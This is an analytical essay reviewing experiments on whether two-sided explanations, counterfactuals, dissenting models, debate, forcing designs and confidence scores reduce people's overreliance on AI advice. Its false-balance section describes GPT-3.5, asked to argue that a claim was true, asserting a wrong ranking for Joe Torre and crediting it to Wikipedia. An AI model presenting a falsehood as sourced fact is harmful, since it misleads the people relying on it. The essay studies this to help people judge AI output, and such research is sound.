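People can easily mistake a counterfactual about a model for a claim about the world. If a model would value a house €50,000 lower with one bathroom fewer, an owner might conclude that adding a bathroom would raise its price by €50,000. But houses with more bathrooms may also be newer or better built, and the model may be using the number of bathrooms as a sign of that. Tešić and Hahn raised this concern about counterfactual explanations in 2022. The risk isn't confined to counterfactuals, since the German property experts did something similar after seeing SHAP scores, when they applied what they had learned from an AI about Green voters to Chemnitz. Counterfactuals may make the mistake more likely, though, because people also use "if" sentences to describe causes.

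Developers can state plainly that a counterfactual describes a change only in the model's prediction. They can also require realistic combinations of features, so that a counterfactual doesn't add three bathrooms to a house without adding floor space. Neither measure establishes what would happen if the owner renovated the house.

This also complicates the best result in favour of contrastive explanations. People learned to choose better exercises because the explanations used an expert's weights and were mostly correct. If a model had learned the wrong weights, the same kind of explanation could teach people its mistakes, and they would repeat them in decisions they made without it.

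### Letting the reader choose the foil

Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves, by asking why the system did one thing instead of another. This would have avoided the explanation about tossing the pancake, and it stops a company from comparing its decision only with weak alternatives. But it works only if the reader has an alternative in mind. Someone who thinks the film review is positive will ask why the model didn't label it positive, but a reader who already agrees that it is negative has no reason to ask, so she won't see the contrast that might have shown her the mistake.

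## Does arguing both for and against an answer reduce overreliance?

A system can argue both for and against its answer without waiting for the reader to ask. Researchers hope that these two-sided explanations will lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. The idea draws on older psychological research, in which people judged their own answers more accurately after thinking of reasons those answers might be wrong.

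### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them estimate the chance that they were right. In one experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. A one-sided explanation may be similarly redundant for a reader who agrees with the AI.

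Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, returned to the death-penalty studies that supporters and opponents had read so differently. They asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more.

In both experiments, people had to come up with the opposing thought themselves. When an AI system supplies it, a reader can skip it or find fault with it, as people do with other unwelcome arguments.

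### Fact-checking with both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims, half of them true.

One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third group saw the claims with a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The fourth group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

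| What people saw with the claim | Correct when the one-sided explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 points when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered accuracy by 14 points when the one-sided explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant, although the figures for wrong explanations come from only about 70 judgments per group.

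Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of claims it gets right, two-sided explanations lose 14 × *a* correct decisions in every 100 and gain 21 × (1 − *a*). At these rates, two-sided explanations produce more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. At its actual accuracy of 78%, people would make about 76 correct decisions in 100 with one-sided explanations and 69 with two-sided ones.

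Two-sided explanations can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The table shows how much more harm it would have to do.

| Share of answers the AI gets right | Harm of accepting a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a right one, at which two sides break even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 times |
| 78% | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 6 times |
| 95% | 12.7 times |

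A doctor deciding whether to operate might well accept a ratio of six, but someone checking trivia would not. The table is based on the assumption that people would respond to each kind of explanation in the same way however accurate the AI was, and they might not.

Si and colleagues told people the AI's verdict when they showed a one-sided explanation, but people who saw both sides had to work out the answer for themselves. Some of both the 14-point loss and the 21-point gain may therefore have come from hiding the verdict rather than from showing both sides.

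Readers did about as well with the Wikipedia paragraphs as with the two-sided explanations when the one-sided explanation was wrong, and somewhat better when it was right. Reading the paragraphs took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

### Exam problems with the answer in view

In a more recent experiment, all participants saw the AI's answer, whichever explanation they received. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. The researchers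 assigned 25 people to each of five groups and paid them for correct judgments.

One group saw only the answer. Two others also saw R1's reasoning trace or a summary of it. The remaining groups saw a one-sided or two-sided justification that a second model had written afterwards. "False trust" in the table is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
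|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided justification | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

By Palod and colleagues' own definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, yet they conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with that group. They acknowledge the group's higher false trust in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject could not tell right answers from wrong ones from the answer alone. That is plausible, but it implies that every kind of explanation helped them a little, which contradicts the conclusion.

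The share of wrong answers accepted doesn't support the conclusion much better. It was about four points higher with one-sided justifications than with no explanation, slightly lower with traces, and three points lower with summaries. Summaries helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though by less than two-sided justifications, which the paper incorrectly describes as the only explanations that did both.

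People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided justifications, at a rate 11 points lower than with one-sided justifications. Palod and colleagues tested this difference with a statistical model that allows for variation between people and between problems. They estimated that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided justifications (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). But when they calculated an effect size from the simple difference between the groups, its interval included zero.

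The percentages imply that people accepted 58 of 100 wrong answers with one-sided justifications and 45 of 96 with two-sided ones. Those counts give an odds ratio of 1.56, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.8. Allowing for differences between people normally widens such an interval, so it is surprising that the model's was narrower. The comparison was also one of 15, a few of which could have looked significant by chance. The experiment is best read as weak evidence in favour of two-sided justifications.

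The trade-off resembles the one in the fact-checking experiment. Compared with one-sided justifications, two-sided ones reduced acceptance of right answers by six percentage points and of wrong answers by 11. They would therefore produce more correct decisions if the AI were right less than about 64% of the time. Both experiments used AI systems that were wrong unusually often, and Palod and colleagues set theirs to be wrong 50% of the time. Such high error rates favour any explanation that makes people more doubtful.

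Confirmation bias could most easily have appeared in people who thought they knew the answer, because they gave it before seeing the AI's. They did worst with two-sided justifications, judging 61.5% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 76.9% for one-sided justifications and 80.0% for the answer alone. The loss seems to have come mainly from rejecting right answers, because false trust was about the same with two-sided justifications (28.6%) as with the answer alone (29.2%). People who were less sure of themselves did better with two-sided justifications than with the answer alone. This contrast is only suggestive, because the groups were probably small and people had sorted themselves into them. But it is the opposite of what a remedy for confirmation bias should produce, since a remedy should help most when people are confident in a wrong answer, without making them doubt a right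 one.

### False balance

Explanations that argue both for and against an answer can create false balance by giving the two sides equal weight even when the evidence strongly favours one. A language model asked to argue against an answer will usually produce an argument, even if the answer is correct.

One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, when in fact he ranked fifth. GPT-3.5 gave the correct rank when Si and colleagues asked it to explain why the claim was false. When they asked it to explain why the claim was true, it generated an explanation that Torre ranks third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". Someone reading both explanations would see two confident statements about his rank, both credited to the same source, and would have no way to choose between them.

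Other arguments were easier to dismiss. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The argument against it treated proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there, and treated Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13".

Mistakes like these can help readers. In their comments, people mostly said they had compared the strength of the two arguments (41.8% of comments) or noticed that both led to the same answer (26.9%). Sometimes GPT-3.5 agreed with a true claim it was supposed to refute. A more capable model might argue for a falsehood without such slips, and readers would lose these clues. But it might also make a stronger case for the truth, so it isn't clear whether better models would improve or worsen the results.

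The same model gave the verdict and wrote both arguments after reading the same paragraphs, so whatever led it to a wrong verdict could also make its argument for the wrong side more convincing. That may be one reason people who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time when the AI's verdict was right but only 56% when it was wrong. The gap could also arise because the claims the AI got wrong were harder, and Si and colleagues found a similar gap among people who saw only the paragraphs.

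An objection can also be true without being evidence that the answer is wrong. In an example from Palod and colleagues, R1 correctly solves an integral, and the case against its answer is that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, make a sign error or forget to halve the result. These are real ways to get the problem wrong, but the objection includes no evidence that R1 made any of these mistakes, and the same list could accompany any answer to the problem.

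If a system always supplies an objection, seeing one doesn't help the reader judge whether the answer is right. In the terms used earlier for highlights, the presence of an objection has a likelihood ratio of one. Only the quality of the objection can help her, and to judge that she may need the knowledge she lacked when she turned to the AI.

### Objections that appear only sometimes

An objection is more informative if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a second AI disagrees with it on 8 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. The first AI is then right in 8 of the 18 cases where the second disagrees (44%) and in 72 of the 82 where it doesn't (88%). A reader would learn something from the disagreement before reading either AI's reasons.

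In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati tested objections from a second model that had actually reached a different answer. Their 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. An AI predicted the answer for each review and was wrong about eight. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw the prediction and its supporting words, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The last group saw the first model's evidence for and against its own prediction.

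People who saw a second model's opposing judgment and evidence accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw one-sided highlights (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than people who saw evidence for and against the prediction from the first model alone (p = 0.009). The opposing evidence apparently helped more because it came with an opposing judgment from another model, and not just because people read more highlights. One-sided highlights did not increase overreliance compared with showing the prediction alone.

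Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues describe this as reducing overreliance without reducing accuracy, but unless accuracy rose by an amount too small for the experiment to detect, people must also have rejected more of the right predictions. Suppose dissent lowered acceptance of the eight wrong predictions by 15 percentage points. Each person would then make 1.2 more correct decisions on those reviews, on average. If their total stayed the same, they must have made 1.2 fewer on the other 12, so their acceptance of right predictions must have fallen by 10 points.

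The experiment also couldn't show whether people learn from the presence of an objection. Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the models disagreed, so everyone in the dissent group saw an objection every time. The two models disagreed on about 10% of the test reviews, and the first was more accurate overall (87% against 79%). In ordinary use, people would therefore see dissent much less often, and when they did, the first model would usually be right.

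Reingold and colleagues also trained models to disagree. In one method, they added the review in question to the training data with the opposite label. With 320 training reviews, this changed the model's prediction for that review 91% of the time, and the new model was still about 84% accurate on other reviews. This method gives the reader a second opinion more often, but a much less informative one, because a model trained to reject a particular answer will do so whether that answer is right or wrong.

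### Objections at moments of high trust

Another way to avoid constant objections is to show them only when people seem likely to accept an answer too easily. In *Adjust for Trust*, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with an AI. After each problem, they learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right, and they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

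People's trust in the AI predicted how they would treat its next answer. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. So the researchers added one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. At those moments, overreliance fell by 10 to 23% and accuracy rose by 8 to 20%, depending on the task and on whether the AI overstated its confidence. With the overconfident AI, people who saw such reasons with every answer did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any.

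The objections also seem to have reduced underreliance in at least one setting, because overreliance and underreliance combined fell by up to 36%. This is surprising, since reasons against an answer should not, by themselves, make people accept more right answers. The objections may have prompted people to think again, and a ten-second wait alone also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

A final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, which answered each question ten times. When a person's trust was high, they saw the reasoning from an attempt that had reached a different answer, if there was one. Here an objection appeared only if the model had given different answers, so seeing one could help people judge the answer. Across all high-trust moments, overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Each group had only 30 people, and the group shown objections also saw extra reasons in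 favour of the answer when their trust was low.

This approach requires measuring people's trust, but few people would rate their trust after every answer outside an experiment. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction. None had a correlation above about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and all were poor at detecting high trust.

A larger gap for anyone interested in confirmation bias is that the researchers measured reliance only when the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They therefore can't say whether an objection helps someone who has made the same mistake as the AI.

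### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes removing the AI's answer altogether. His alternative, evaluative AI, doesn't necessarily recommend anything. The person chooses a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and asks for the evidence for and against it. The system can also help rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to explore.

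Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using a measure called weight of evidence. For a feature *x* and a hypothesis *h*,

weight of evidence = log ( P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) )

A feature's weight of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses are central. A central location then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "expensive". If 20% of expensive houses and 50% of others have no fireplace, the lack of one has a weight of log 0.4, or about −0.9. If the features are independent, their weights add up, so a central house without a fireplace has a total of about 0.2, which slightly supports "expensive".

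The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's recommended price and the evidence for and against it. A second saw the same evidence but was not told the recommendation or which price the evidence was about. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation.

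| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence on all three prices reduced overreliance by about 21 points and increased underreliance by about 7. But overreliance was almost as low in the second group, which saw no evidence about the other prices. This suggests that most of the reduction came from hiding the recommendation. Evidence on the other prices mainly helped people find the right answer again, reducing underreliance from 41.3% to 24.4%.

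The trade-off looks better here than in the fact-checking experiment, but it still depends on the model's accuracy. With three prices to choose from, someone who avoids the model's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. Even if everyone who avoided it chose correctly, the model would have to be right less than about 76% of the time for evidence on all three prices to produce more correct decisions than a recommendation.

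Le and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. People shown evidence on all three prices scored 0.267, significantly better than the 0.290 of people given a recommendation. But giving every answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25, so none of the groups judged their own answers well.

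In a smaller study, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Some who saw evidence on all three prices noticed when two of them had similar support, and took this as a sign that the model was uncertain. A single recommendation hides this useful information. But for one house, all the evidence supported "medium" and much of it counted strongly against "high". Everyone in the group chose "medium", although the right answer was "high". Seeing evidence on every option didn't help them here, because it all came from the same model, which was confidently wrong.

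*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) later found no significant improvement in decisions when a system offered evidence for and against each option but displayed it only when people asked. People also made little use of the evidence. Participants in the house-price experiment didn't have to ask for it, which may explain why that experiment's results were more encouraging. Someone who has already settled on "medium" may never ask for the evidence about "high".

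### Debate

In these experiments, nobody answered the objections. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and can rebut each other before a person or another model chooses an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with a single persuader, which argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the text, and the system checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. They also did better with debate than with a single persuader. Michael and colleagues (2023) had found a similar advantage with human debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing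 one persuader.

The genuine quotations may have mattered as much as the argument between two sides. In an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022), reading one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, without rebuttals, did not make people more accurate. Reading short extracts from the text did. In the fact-checking experiment, people did at least as well overall with the Wikipedia paragraphs as with two-sided explanations.

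The comparison with a single persuader also favours debate because that adviser is right only half the time, well below all the break-even points calculated above. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, a person who accepted every answer would do better than Khan's human judges did after a debate. Debate makes more sense when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when the adviser might be trying to mislead.

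Few of these studies recorded what people believed beforehand, but Rahman and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and had them judge claims about it with the help of either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics, whose beliefs more often conflicted with the evidence.

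## Do other remedies work as well?

Counterfactual inputs, contrastive explanations and opposing arguments all give people more to read. The case for showing them is weaker if people could avoid the same mistakes by pausing to think, checking how sure the AI is, or looking at the evidence themselves.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. In medicine, examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and asking the doctor to rule out an alternative. Studies suggest these steps improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about their biases does.

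Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice a few years before the exercise experiment. They asked 199 crowdworkers to look at photographs of meals and choose, for each meal, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice was from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested both, and estimated how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar the flavours were. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

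Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers planned to analyse these three forcing designs as one group. They then compared the three with each other and found no significant differences.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time and chose the right one 8% of the time. People with a forcing design removed the named ingredient 48% of the time and chose the right one 27% of the time. People with no AI chose the right one for 49% of the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. For the whole decision, including the replacement, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

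Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient to remove about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since people with forcing did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. Judging by the averages, they chose correctly on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. At these rates, forcing would produce more correct choices only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time.

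Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the differences in ratings were small. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their trust was slightly lower (3.72, compared with 3.91), and so was their wish to use the system often, but both differences could be due to chance. There is better evidence that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

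The researchers also measured how much people enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the whole decision only for people who scored high on this trait, who went from 2% to 11% correct. People who scored low went from 3% to 6%. But forcing helped both groups choose the ingredient to remove, with gains of 21 and 17 points.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by changing the effort a decision takes. People may still put that effort into the wrong question. Miller objects in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that people in such experiments still get an explanation only of the AI's choice, with no useful information about the other options. None of the three forcing designs required people to think of an alternative, as doctors must when they have to rule one out.

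### Does answering first help, or give people something to defend?

A person who answers first can compare her answer with the AI's, but she may also become attached to her own. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing an AI's recommendation, because it could not anchor their first judgement. Their own experiment included people who answered first and people who saw the advice at once, but the combined results can't show how much answering first contributed.

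Most other experiments can't measure the effect of answering first because they have everyone do it. By Raees and Papangelis's counts, only two of their 22 experiments seem to have tested people both with and without this step.

If answering first only makes people more stubborn, it will often do harm. Suppose a reader is right about 60% of film reviews and the AI about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 reviews, they would disagree on 44:

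| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader right** | 48 | 12 |
| **Reader wrong** | 32 | 8 |

If committing to an answer made her ten percentage points less likely to switch whenever she and the AI disagreed, she would avoid 1.2 mistakes and make 3.2 new ones. To help, answering first would have to make her better at judging when to keep her own answer, perhaps by making her curious about why the AI answered differently, as Buçinca and colleagues hoped.

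Curiosity of this kind wouldn't help with the eight reviews on which she and the AI make the same mistake, because people tend to read less when the AI agrees with their first answer. Waiting may have a similar problem. The researchers expected people to form a hypothesis during the 30 seconds and then check whether the explanation supported it. A one-sided explanation will usually support a hypothesis that matches the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

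### Leaving the last step to the reader

A system can also make people think by giving them a partial explanation that they have to complete. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a version in which GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it.

Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. For the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. One group got an answer with an explanation, and another got only the explanation and had to work out which answer it supported. A third group saw the full advice with a reminder to verify it. For the last group, the researchers shaded words red or pink if the model had given them a low probability as it wrote.

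The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| What people saw | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 44% | 71% |
| The same, with doubtful words shaded | 38% | 52% |
| Explanation without the answer | 37% | 58% |

People accepted significantly less wrong advice when the answer was left out or doubtful words were shaded. No remedy significantly changed how often they accepted right advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that the remedies reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which they measured by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. This ratio was 1.17 in the comparison group and significantly higher only with the reminder, at 1.62 (p = 0.04).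 But it was nearly as high when the answer was left out, at 1.54 (p = 0.09), so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out the answer fails to improve appropriate reliance.

The reminder's success is also doubtful. It was the same for every answer, so it could not show which answers were wrong, though it may have prompted people to look again. It made no significant difference to appropriate reliance on the bean estimates. The study also made so many comparisons that one or two were likely to look significant by chance. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder they saw every day.

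None of the remedies significantly changed final accuracy on the logic questions. People had been right only 36% of the time without advice, so those who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own.

In the jar task, Bo and colleagues left out the final calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards advice better than their own estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and for advice that was no better, it fell from 85% to 57%. Many people apparently skipped the sum and ignored the advice, whether good or bad. Those who had to do the sum also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first estimate.

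### Telling people how sure the AI is

A confidence score, unlike a fixed reminder, can vary with the answer, so it can help people decide which answers to doubt. This works best if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the answers marked "70% confident" are right.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared confidence scores with explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the scores brought people's trust closer to the model's actual performance, while explanations had no noticeable effect on it. But the scores alone did not improve the decisions people made with the AI.

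Trust can improve without decisions improving. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. It is confident about 70 of them and gets 63 right, and unsure about the other 30 and gets 17 right. A sensible person accepts the confident answers and decides the other 30 questions herself. If she is right on 70% of those, she scores 84, better than the AI alone. If she is right on only half, she scores 78, worse than if she had accepted every answer. Knowing when the AI is unsure helps her only if she is more accurate than the AI on those questions.

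In the meal experiment, one of the groups that saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and the group that saw only the explanation. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance and cognitive forcing as having a positive effect, but each entry is based on a single study.

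An AI's stated certainty can influence people even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. The AI was right about half of them, and its stated certainty was high equally often for right and wrong verdicts. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

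Another remedy is to put the AI's uncertainty into words. Warren and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others in which adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." to a model's answers reduced overreliance. Warren and colleagues tested a more detailed version, with explanations of which passages in the evidence had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. People who read these explanations relied on 32.1% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5% for people who saw only the verdict and its score. This difference could easily be due to chance, and some people found the explanations contradictory.

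The shaded words in the logic experiment had a different weakness. A word can have a low probability just because a synonym would fit as well, as with "big" and "large", so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that the claim is doubtful. The shading seems to have made people distrust the advice in general, since they accepted less of it, right or wrong, and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

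### Showing people the evidence

Warren and colleagues also let everyone open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. By contrast, most people in the experiment with the chatbot Theta never clicked the links.

Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among people who saw only the verdict and its score, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who also read a justification. Yet the second group did not use significantly more wrong verdicts (39.5%, compared with 35.5%). Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance if people can check them against the evidence. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

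That is a reasonable suggestion, but the experiment can't show that the evidence made the difference, because everyone had access to it. People could also easily avoid a mistake by choosing to do more research instead of using the verdict. That option may also be why they didn't use 27% of the correct verdicts.

People who trusted the AI more relied less on the documents and more on its explanations. The correlations were weak, and people may have lost trust because of what they read. But if trust came first, the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict were also the least likely to check it.

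Evidence can be misleading too. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A system could also select only the documents that support its verdict. Reading the evidence does not prevent confirmation bias either, since supporters and opponents of the death penalty who read the same studies judged them differently.

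### Comparing the remedies

Each row of the table compares a remedy with a one-sided explanation in the same experiment. The last three rows come from the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues and the stroke experiment by Lee and Chew.

| What the user sees | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Time cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice after a first answer, a wait or a click (Buçinca and colleagues) | −16 points | About −5 points (estimated from accuracy) | 30 seconds for the wait | 199 people; clear for only one of the two choices |
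| AI's confidence when it is unsure (Buçinca and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change | One extra line to read | Few wrong suggestions per person |
| Explanation without the answer (Bo and colleagues) | −19 points | −8 points | Much longer | 400 people in four groups, but only two logic questions |
| Doubtful words shaded (Bo and colleagues) | −18 points | −14 points | Longer | Same experiment |
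| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | −12 points | +5 points | Very little | Same experiment; no clear benefit on the second task |
| Wikipedia paragraphs instead of an explanation | −19 points | −8 points | About 90 seconds per claim | 16 people per group |
| Arguments for and against | −21 points | −14 points | A second argument to read | Same experiment |
| Counterfactual inputs added to a chart | −46 points | −20 points | 18 seconds per decision | 17 people |

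Only remedies from the same experiment can be compared directly. In such comparisons, leaving out the answer looks better than shading doubtful words, and the Wikipedia paragraphs look better than arguments for and against, though both comparisons are imprecise. The other comparisons are between experiments that used different tasks and counted results differently. Bo and colleagues, for example, counted only cases where the person and the AI had disagreed, so we can't tell from their figures whether any of their remedies helps someone who has made the same mistake as the AI.

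Counterfactual inputs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by far the most, but they were tested in the smallest experiment, with an AI that was wrong more often than right. They also reduced acceptance of right advice, by about four points for every ten-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice. The Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation without an answer had about the same trade-off.

None of these experiments compared counterfactual inputs with a simpler remedy, such as a wait of the same length.
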